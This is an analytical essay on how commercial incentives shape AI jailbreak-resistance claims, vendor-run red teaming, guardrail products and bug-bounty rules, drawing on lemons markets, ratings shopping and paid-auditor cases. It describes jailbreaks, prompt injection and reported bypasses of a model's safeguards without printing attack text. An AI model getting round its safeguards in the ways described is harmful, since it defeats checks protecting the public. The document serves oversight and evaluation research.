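# Commercial Incentives Behind Jailbreak-Resistance Claims and the Credibility of Vendor-Run Red Teaming

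## What a jailbreak-resistance claim says and who profits from it

Companies that sell AI systems build them to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing ransomware or making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Model developers, cloud companies and makers of protective filters all advertise resistance to jailbreaks, and often the company making the claim also pays for the tests behind it, hosts them or sets their rules. Business customers can seldom repeat those tests, so they have to judge the claim by what the seller publishes and by who stands to gain.

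### The basic terms

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get answers to requests that the safeguards block only as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

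Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though sellers often mention them together. The attacker tries to take over an AI system's behaviour by hiding instructions in material the system will read, and the user may not know. Lakera's *Prompt Defense*, the documentation for a commercial filter, gives the examples of a compromised web page and a poisoned reply from a software tool.

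Companies deploy safeguard classifiers against both attacks. These are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A guardrail product is a filter that a company sells, separately or as part of a platform, to screen the inputs and outputs of a customer's AI system. Making any such filter stricter reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. When Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 to stop a reported bypass in over 99% of cases, the new version also flagged more ordinary coding work. Buyers can learn little from a block rate without a false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate.

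Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term from American military war games through cybersecurity to AI. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated test. Harder tests use adaptive attacks, which testers design or adjust for the particular defence. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, notes that testers vary their attacks from model to model, which makes results hard to compare across exercises. Ofcom also found no industry standard for what makes a good exercise.

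First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by someone the developer hires, and third-party testing by someone independent of the developer. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report under the company's rules. It doesn't fit neatly into these categories because the testers are outsiders but the company decides what counts. Red teaming is vendor-run if the seller of the tested product controls its scope, testers, pay or publication, no matter who does the attacking.

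Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that a product has none, and CSET warns that people often take the exercise itself as a guarantee of safety. Developers acknowledge this limit. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably beyond any provider at present, and that someone will likely find universal jailbreaks in time. The dispute is therefore about how hard a product is to break and what evidence would show it.

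### Who gains from the claim

A credible jailbreak-resistance claim can let a developer sell a model to more customers, but the developer can lose those customers if the claim is disputed. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as those on cybersecurity and biology, to a less capable model. Anthropic called these safeguards "now robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The US government learned of a reported bypass and, three days after the launch, put export controls on both models. Anthropic then cut off every customer. Public access to Fable 5 returned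 on 1 July.

Developers also have a reason to loosen their safeguards, because blocked requests annoy paying users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed adjusted safety interventions alongside lower costs among the things the September release, Fable 5.1, offered customers. Reputation is another incentive. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic houses its red team in the policy division and, unlike other labs, gives it the explicit task of publicising its findings.

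Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Fable 5 through their clouds, so a reassuring claim helps their sales too. But Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the June export controls, and all three companies are now helping Anthropic draft a scale for jailbreak severity. Amazon also trains its own models, and it selected and funded ten academic teams for the contest described in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), where teams built either automated attackers or safe coding assistants.

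Snowflake and Databricks run platforms where companies store and analyse their data. Both now bundle filters with access to AI models, which gives cautious customers one less reason to move their data elsewhere. Specialist guardrail sellers also connect their products to these platforms, as Alice has done with its WonderFence filter on Databricks.

Data companies supply people who help train models and people who attack them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the model's tests and known risks, mentions data-work platforms whose workers do both jobs. Scale AI, a large data company, also sells evaluations, so it can end up measuring models that its own data helped build. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale AI sponsored a contest's prize pool and helped judge the entries. The contest collected benchmark questions, so it shows that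 Scale AI had overlapping roles but isn't evidence about jailbreak testing.

Red-teaming firms and guardrail sellers profit from claiming both that models are weak and that their own products are strong. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reported for 0DIN, a firm that catalogues jailbreaks, that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The figures for two earlier Claude models were 91 and 130. Although the decline favours Anthropic, the headline favours 0DIN, which has as much reason to count jailbreaks generously as Anthropic has to count them strictly.

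### What business buyers read

In May, Snowflake (2026) introduced Cortex AI Guardrails and promised that it would block "zero-day style" injections and jailbreaks, meaning attacks that defenders have not seen before, in real time. Customers on the Enterprise edition or above can switch the filter on. The announcement gives no block rate, false-alarm rate or description of a test. The mechanism it describes is also narrower than that promise. The filter inspects what software tools send back before the model reads it, which is a defence against prompt injection, but Snowflake does not explain there how it would catch a jailbreak that a user types directly. The product documentation, Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails*, is worded no more cautiously, stating that the filter will "detect and neutralize malicious intent".

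The equivalent filter from Databricks "denies prompt-injection and jailbreak attempts", according to the company's documentation. In *How to safeguard AI workloads with Unity Gateway Guardrails*, Lortz demonstrates it with an invented coffee company that is setting up a marketing assistant. The company uses an OpenAI model through Databricks and adds several filters, which can use a smaller OpenAI model as their default judge. Only one of the four prompts it tries is a jailbreak attempt, and the jailbreak filter stops it. The same filter also stops a request to disparage a competitor, which a different rule should have caught. Lortz reports this mismatch and sensibly advises customers to collect misses and false alarms from their own traffic. The demonstration shows how the product works, but one blocked attack can't measure how reliably the filter stops jailbreaks.

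Gray Swan, an American red-teaming firm that also sells a filter called Cygnal, makes an even bolder claim. It advertises Cygnal as having the highest block rate, the lowest false-alarm rate and the shortest delay on the market. Its home page names no rival and cites no test to support this ranking. The page does display a row of logos, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

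### Who pays, and where the attacks go

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and brought in external evaluators for some of the rest. Even an outside firm can work largely on the vendor's terms. Under an arrangement Snowflake announced with the security firm PromptArmor, Snowflake may give the firm access to selected unreleased features, and the firm reports its findings privately to Snowflake. PromptArmor is an independent company, as Snowflake says, but the engagement is still vendor-run red teaming, and buyers learn only what Snowflake chooses to share.

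Contests draw on a wider pool of attackers, and part of the prize money comes from companies with models to test. By Gray Swan's count, its first contest, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models. The following spring it ran a challenge with the UK institute. Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* credits the two companies with helping to raise the prize money to $170,000. Gray Swan (2025) also listed OpenAI as a supporter and announced that the US government's AI institute would join the UK institute in judging entries. Government judges are a check on the sponsors, at least over which attacks count. By October 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the firm and "leading AI labs" were offering $300,000.

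Individual contestants make modest sums. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiles a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge.

The attacks themselves are worth more than that to Gray Swan, which uses them to train two products it sells to businesses, Cygnal and an automated attacker called Shade. The contests had produced more than a million recorded attacks by May 2026, when investors put in $40 million, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, which Link (2026) wrote for the company. Snowflake's venture arm was one of the investors, and Snowflake's platform now integrates Gray Swan's protection. Some of the material does become public. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US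 government's AI testing centre, describes a research paper based on one contest's data that CAISI published with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers.

Gray Swan's lead investor, Wing Venture Capital, writes in *Investing in Gray Swan* that developers name Gray Swan in the documents they publish to show that their models are safe, and that this standing is becoming "a wedge into the enterprise". Developers can cite an outside tester in their system cards, and those citations help Gray Swan sell its filters. Gray Swan would risk that standing if it published a damaging result on a major developer, though Wing gives no sign that Gray Swan has ever held one back. Wing also counts it as an advantage that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety committee, which can halt a release. Because OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, Kolter's roles at the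 two companies are a conflict of interest on their face, whether or not they have ever affected a decision.

### The parts of one claim

A typical claim is "no universal jailbreak in N hours of testing". When Fable 5 launched, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's figure as more than 1,000 hours. Days later, Anthropic put the total at "thousands of hours". Neither number means much unless the reader also knows which version of the system was tested, for what kind of harm, by whom, with how much effort, and what counted as success.

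The system tested may not be the one on sale. SC Media reported that two outside firms, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, tested Fable's safeguards applied to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Such a test can show whether the filter lets a request through, but not how the stronger model would have responded, and an attack may fail because of the weaker model's limits rather than the filter's strength. Results also go out of date when the system changes. Anthropic put a retrained classifier in front of Fable 5 when it returned to the market, so the hours of testing logged before the launch apply to a system that customers no longer use.

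Readers can easily overlook which kinds of harm a jailbreak-resistance claim covers. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, which leaves out biology and everything else. It also excludes fraud, scams and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets from the scope of its cyber classifiers. By contrast, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried 7,826 harmful requests across ten categories. What counts as a jailbreak can also change. Amazon's reported bypass got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what counted as a bypass in June was permitted by September.

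Anthropic's total combines testing hours from the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff. An employee's hour counts the same as a government specialist's, although the two testers may have had different access and different reasons to keep trying.

Hours are a crude measure of effort because they don't show how many people took part, how much of the work they automated or how long any one of them pursued a line of attack. Persistence can matter a lot. SC Media reported that 10a Labs failed to get help with ransomware in 20 hours, while Trajectory Labs, working for five days with custom software, got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

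The meaning of a jailbreak-resistance claim depends mostly on how the vendor defines a successful jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug bounty in which Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and recognised a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. If someone had got nine detailed answers, Anthropic could still have reported that no universal jailbreak was found. For Fable 5, the company published no such number, only the phrase "very broadly". The usefulness of the outputs also matters. Kovacs of the trade outlet SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. By that standard, 0DIN's report of 11 working jailbreaks and Anthropic's report of no universal one can both be true.

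Anthropic changed its wording with Fable 5.1 and now states that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its draft scale, which adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A technique scores zero on that last measure if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A universal jailbreak could therefore fall short of critical because the expert who found it kept it confidential. Anthropic may also raise a score when a single output is dangerous enough, so a narrow jailbreak could reach critical. Because the old and new claims are about different things, a buyer cannot read the new one as an update of the old.

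Percentages need the same scrutiny. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its GPT-6 Astra model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than the model before it, based on the company's own programme of internal and external testing. OpenAI reports in a separate post that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose the requests, and the figure covers only the model's own refusals. The product also has classifiers, so the success rate of attacks on the version customers pay for could be well below the 8.5% of requests Astra didn't refuse, or above it if the attacker adapts to the defences.

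## Why sellers and paid testers shade results, in theory and in other industries

OpenAI could choose the requests behind its 91.5% figure, and Anthropic could decide what counted as a universal jailbreak, because hardly any customer can repeat the tests. Economists have studied markets where buyers cannot easily check sellers' claims since 1970. Environmental regulators, doctors and investors have also long dealt with testers paid by the seller. Their evidence suggests that published results can be too favourable even when nobody lies.

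### When buyers cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described a used-car market in which owners know from driving their cars whether they are good, but buyers can't tell. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") therefore have to sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the average car on offer gets worse and buyers lower what they will pay.

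In Akerlof's example, the market disappears even though every sale could leave both sides better off. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car still for sale is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car for sale is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so no one trades.

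Security products still sell, but a milder version of the problem applies to them. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who paid for it. If every filter is advertised as stopping jailbreaks, a company has no reason to pay extra for one that does.

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson brought this kind of economics to computer security in 2001. *Why Information Security is Hard* argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless until fraud became an epidemic. American banks spent less on security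 and suffered much less fraud. Anderson saw a similar split in product evaluation. Under the older Orange Book scheme, the party that relied on a product evaluated it, whereas under its successor, the Common Criteria, a commercial laboratory paid by the vendor does.

Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods. Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objected that security sellers are as ill-informed as buyers, and called the result a market for silver bullets. The objection is fair for jailbreaks, since no developer can know about attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a developer does know which tests it ran, which it left out and which went badly, and that gives it enough of an advantage over buyers for selective publication to work.

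### Why silence does not give bad sellers away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the best reply to Akerlof in separate 1981 papers, arguing that good sellers will publish proof of their quality and so expose the bad ones.

Suppose products come in ten grades and sellers can prove their grade at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so every seller graded six or higher gains by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a grade between one and five, and they assume an average of 3. Now the sellers of fours and fives gain by publishing. The sellers of threes follow for the same reason, then the sellers of twos, until only the worst products have no published grade. Lecture notes from MIT call this the "Full Disclosure Principle" and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle. If it held for jailbreak tests, regulators would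 not need to require publication, because buyers could treat silence as bad news.

Buyers often can't treat a vendor's silence about jailbreak tests as a sign of a bad result, because they don't know what the vendor knows. When an outside firm reports privately to a vendor, as PromptArmor does to Snowflake, a vendor that publishes nothing may have had a bad result, a good one or no test at all. If buyers penalize silence, they penalize honest vendors that never commissioned a test along with those hiding failures.

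The reasoning also requires results to be comparable on a single scale. Anthropic reports hours without a universal cyber jailbreak, while OpenAI reports a refusal rate on its own set of requests, so a buyer cannot rank the two results. A vendor with a poor result on one measure can also publish a good result on another instead of staying silent.

Published security test results can leave out the failures. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian laboratory, tested products that detect intruders on company computers and certified nine of them. It lists only the products that passed, gives the other vendors private feedback and does not state in its announcement how many entered. Keeping failures private probably makes vendors more willing to take part, and those that fail can use the feedback to improve. But a customer who cannot find a product on the list cannot tell whether it failed or never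 entered.

### Publishing the best of several tests

A seller who runs several tests can mislead buyers without faking any of them. Suppose that a strong product passes a test 90% of the time and a weak one 50%, and that a buyer initially thinks the product is equally likely to be either. If the seller must run exactly one test and publish the result, out of 100 strong and 100 weak products, 90 strong and 50 weak ones will pass. A pass therefore raises the buyer's belief that the product is strong to 90/140, or 64%. A failure lowers it to 17%.

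The seller might instead run four tests in private and publish only the best result. A strong product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing all four, and a weak one has a 1 in 16 chance, so nearly every seller can publish a pass. A buyer who sees one should put the probability that the product is strong at 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9375), or about 52%.

| Private tests run | Chance a strong product has a pass to show | Chance a weak product has a pass to show | Belief in "strong" after a published pass |
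|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 99% | 75% | 57% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 87.5% | 53% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 93.75% | 52% |

All four reports are accurate. A buyer who thinks the published one was the only one will be too confident, at 64%. A buyer who knows about the other three is not misled but learns almost nothing, and the seller of a strong product loses a way to stand out. That seller would have done better to publish all four, because four passes out of four would raise the buyer's belief to 91%.

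The calculation assumes that each test is independent. Repeating an identical test on the same weak product would often produce the same failure, but a seller can make the results more independent by changing the testers, the kind of harm or the definition of success. If a vendor instead repairs the flaw exposed by a failed test and then tests again, its product has improved, so the final pass deserves more weight than the table gives it. Buyers need to see the failed tests to tell whether a vendor repaired its product or just kept changing the test until it passed.

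Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, analysed the same behaviour in credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In their model, every rating agency gives an unbiased estimate, but the company selling the debt collects several ratings and discloses only the most favourable, so the published ratings are biased. They quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, who described banks that paid only for the rating they wanted. If they didn't get it, they adjusted the numbers or tried a competitor.

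Issuers gain little by shopping for ratings of simple assets, because agencies mostly agree about them and the best of several ratings is little better than any one. They gain more with complex assets, where ratings vary more. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse. Agreement between tests would also reduce the bias in the example above. If strong products passed each test 99% of the time and weak ones 1%, a buyer shown a pass picked from four tests could still be 96% sure that the product was strong.

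Jailbreak tests look more like the complex assets. 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs reported very different results on Fable's safeguards, and a vendor that held both reports and could publish only one would have had a clear incentive to choose the more favorable one.

### What keeps sellers honest

Sellers also have strong reasons to test hard and report fairly. Business customers renew contracts and talk to each other, so a vendor that exaggerates can lose far more than one sale. The consequences of a public failure can be severe, as Anthropic found when it had to cut off its Fable 5 customers, so vendors want to find their products' weaknesses before anyone else does. Testers have reputations to protect as well. If public jailbreaks kept following a firm's clean reports, the reports would soon be worth nothing to the vendors who buy them.

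History gives this argument some support. Issuers have paid for credit ratings since the 1970s, and Skreta and Veldkamp point out that for most of that time agencies raised ratings more often than they cut them, which would be unlikely if ratings had been inflated for decades. They suggest that the incentive to shop for ratings took effect only once assets became complex enough. Before then, concern for reputation may have restrained the agencies, or there may have been little to gain.

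Vendors can also do things that outsiders cannot, such as testing unreleased versions, reading their own logs and fixing what they find. NSS Labs' *Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet Given All Clear After Firewall Hiccups* reports that after outside testers exposed flaws in firewalls from two large security companies, both companies acknowledged the results, issued updates within a couple of weeks and scheduled new tests. Because outsiders found the flaws, the episode is better evidence of how fast vendors repair products than of how well they test them.

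Even a very large testing effort leaves gaps. Anderson illustrated this with an imaginary program containing a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who spends ten million hours will find thousands but will probably still miss the attacker's. Anderson put the chance that the defender had found it after a year at 10%, but his assumptions give 1%, which strengthens his point. The example makes "thousands of hours" of jailbreak testing sound less reassuring, but it probably overstates the problem, since one change to a classifier can block many related jailbreaks at once. Anderson acknowledged that a single software fix may likewise remove a whole family of bugs.

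In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, having investors rather than sellers commission ratings reduces the bias but could cause the market for information to collapse. One likely reason is that every investor would rather read a rating that someone else had bought. AI customers might behave the same way, leaving fewer tests overall.

The argument from reputation is weaker than it looks because a tester needs the good opinion of whoever hires it. If the vendor hires the tester, a reputation for leniency may be worth more to the tester than one for accuracy.

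### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested this directly. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator could shut a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and had recently disconnected about one in ten of the plants studied.

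A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, with 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter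 of auditors and 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges remeasured, 59% of readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures. A plant just within the limit would attract less suspicion than one with very low readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

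The new arrangement cut such false readings by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants making the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were still more truthful under the new system, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors.

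They introduced all the changes as one package, so they could not separate the effects of each. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients, and without the remeasurements a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. The package did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries. They do show that in Gujarat, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence were not enough to prevent false reporting while the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

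### Drug trials and credit ratings

Medicine has more studies of sponsorship than any other field discussed here, and its bias is harder to see. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51). The review could not settle whether they also differed on harmful side effects, because only four papers had usable data and the confidence interval for their combined estimate ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

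Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or, as far as standard checks could detect, in selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often.

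Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can sway a study, according to the review it covers, beginning with how they frame the question. A company can run a flawless trial against a weak competitor. Similarly, an AI developer can report an accurate refusal rate on requests that its model was always likely to refuse, and an auditor who checked only the calculation would find nothing wrong.

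The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias definitive, but the review itself rates the evidence as moderate in quality for favourable results and low for favourable conclusions. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, and companies may invest in products they already expect to work, so some of the 27% could reflect good guesses about drugs rather than bias in the studies.

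Research on credit ratings gives more direct evidence of the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans resold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Honest differences in method might explain why two agencies disagree, but they don't easily explain why the disagreement would grow with the money involved.

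Reforms have mostly left issuers paying for their own ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a grade it likes. An upfront fee would not by itself stop an issuer from collecting several ratings and showing investors the best one.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

A test that the vendor does not control can go wrong in other ways. NSS Labs, a Texas company that tested security software, sold private tests to vendors and reports comparing products to customers. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to privately test Falcon, a program that protects company computers. CrowdStrike complained, among other things, that the tests had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019).

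While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs got the software through another company. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving outsiders access and banned "any competitive analysis". CrowdStrike sued in February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its results at a large security conference.

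In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. The judge found no sign that NSS Labs had used confidential material from the private tests, or that it knew of the terms in the other company's contract. He also accepted that NSS Labs' business would be at risk if vendors could stop publication whenever they disputed a method. A delay would have done lasting damage, because test results lose their value once newer products replace the ones tested. The judge wrote that the public had "a very real interest" in information about products, and CrowdStrike was free to rebut the findings in public.

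NSS Labs ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating. The full comparison cost $2,500, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. Cylance, a rival that came third, issued a press release about its rating. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test Results* reports that George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, objected that NSS Labs made money from selling reports and that security products had no neutral testing house. In the same article, Vikram Phatak, who ran NSS Labs, said the lawsuit kept his company from debating the facts in public, though the judge had counted on that debate.

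In September 2018 NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards body, alleging that they had conspired to keep it from testing the vendors' products. NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs then retracted its results for CrowdStrike's Falcon and apologised. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes the statement in which NSS Labs conceded that the testing was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's ability to block attacks. If that is right, customers had spent two years with a misleading result, and CrowdStrike had been right to object.

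The settlement required the retraction, though. According to *Injunction & Public Apology*, an account by CrowdStrike's lawyers at Tyz Law Group, NSS Labs had to admit publicly that its testing was incomplete and inaccurate. The law firm later won an injunction to enforce the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the retraction came from a fresh look at the data and how much from the cost of continuing the lawsuit. Three months after the settlement, CrowdStrike (2019) was advertising its high ranking in other companies' tests, so it had not rejected outside testing in general.

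A judge dismissed NSS Labs' antitrust claims against the remaining defendants that August but allowed it to amend them. SearchSecurity reported that NSS Labs dropped the suit instead. The company closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) cites former employees who said it had been short of money long before, some of whom thought the antitrust suit had probably cost more than it could spare. The lawsuits don't fully explain the closure, but they show that a tester may win the right to publish and still be unable to afford the disputes that follow.

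### Where AI testing differs

Selective publication is probably a greater danger in AI than in these older industries. Gujarat's plants had to file an audit, whereas AI vendors can mostly decide which tests to commission and which results to advertise. A drug trial may also take years, while an AI developer with an automated attacker can rerun a test overnight with different requests or a different definition of success, so four private attempts may be a low guess.

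Proposals for AI audits borrow from the Gujarat experiment, but remeasurement is its hardest safeguard to copy. A second team could put the same instruments in the same chimney about ten days later and expect a similar reading if the first was honest. Two good red teams may get different results because one thought of a better attack or because the vendor changed the model between tests. A gap between two jailbreak tests would therefore be much weaker evidence that a tester had shaded the result.

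Public AI models are subject to a check that bonds and factories lack. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a new model on the day it comes out, as 0DIN did with Fable 5, so a seller who exaggerates risks quick embarrassment. The argument that reputation keeps sellers honest is therefore stronger for a widely used chatbot than for a guardrail product in a customer's private system, where a successful attack may never become public.

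Gujarat's auditors gained by pleasing the plants, but some AI testers gain more from alarming results, and a vendor that disputes their findings may be right. If NSS Labs' retraction is accurate, Falcon scored poorly in 2017 at least partly because it was tested with the wrong settings. Testers could easily make the same mistake with guardrail products, which also have settings.

NSS Labs, which reopened in July 2025 under the ownership of its senior partners, now tests AI guardrail products itself. NSS Labs (2025) described its services as confidential testing. In April 2026 it published a test method that uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Its lead partner is Keysight Technologies, which builds test environments. Vendors do not see all the test cases in advance, so they cannot tune their products to the whole test.

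NSS Labs will test each product only on the features that its vendor publicly documents, and it does not aim to declare a single winner. This spares vendors from failing at things they never promised, but it also lets them avoid a test by leaving a feature out of their documentation. Buyers would then be comparing products tested on different features, and without a common scale they could not treat a missing result as bad news.

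## How contest rules, bounty terms and licences shape what outsiders can find and publish

NSS Labs lets a vendor narrow a test by leaving a feature undocumented. AI developers have far more control over the outsiders who test their models, because they write the rules of their own bug bounties and supply the models for public contests. The rules affect which attacks people try, which ones count and what the public hears afterwards. Developers have a good reason for some restrictions, since a published attack could help someone make a weapon, but several restrictions cover much more than dangerous material.

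### Which attacks earn money

Most public bounties don't pay for jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, offers up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data but excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's public bounty, under a policy dated May 2026, pays for flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. It doesn't cover jailbreaks, though anyone who finds one can email the details. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened another public bounty for AI misuse and safety problems that also excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on particular harms.

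In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained that Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. This is true when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon harms people outside the session. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it struggles to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly solved this problem in their biology bounties by scoring entries against a fixed list of questions. Google's best argument is that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so the company could keep paying for them without ever making the model safe. But a company could limit its bounty to universal jailbreaks or pay for a fixed number of them.

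OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that the company called model safety problems "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI now pays for some jailbreaks in private, so it no longer treats this as a reason to exclude them all.

Excluding jailbreaks from a bounty also keeps them out of its statistics. Google received more than 140 reports of flaws in its generative AI products in the bounty's first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox give no such figures for jailbreaks. They say Google planned to fund research on jailbreaks, but Google would choose the researchers.

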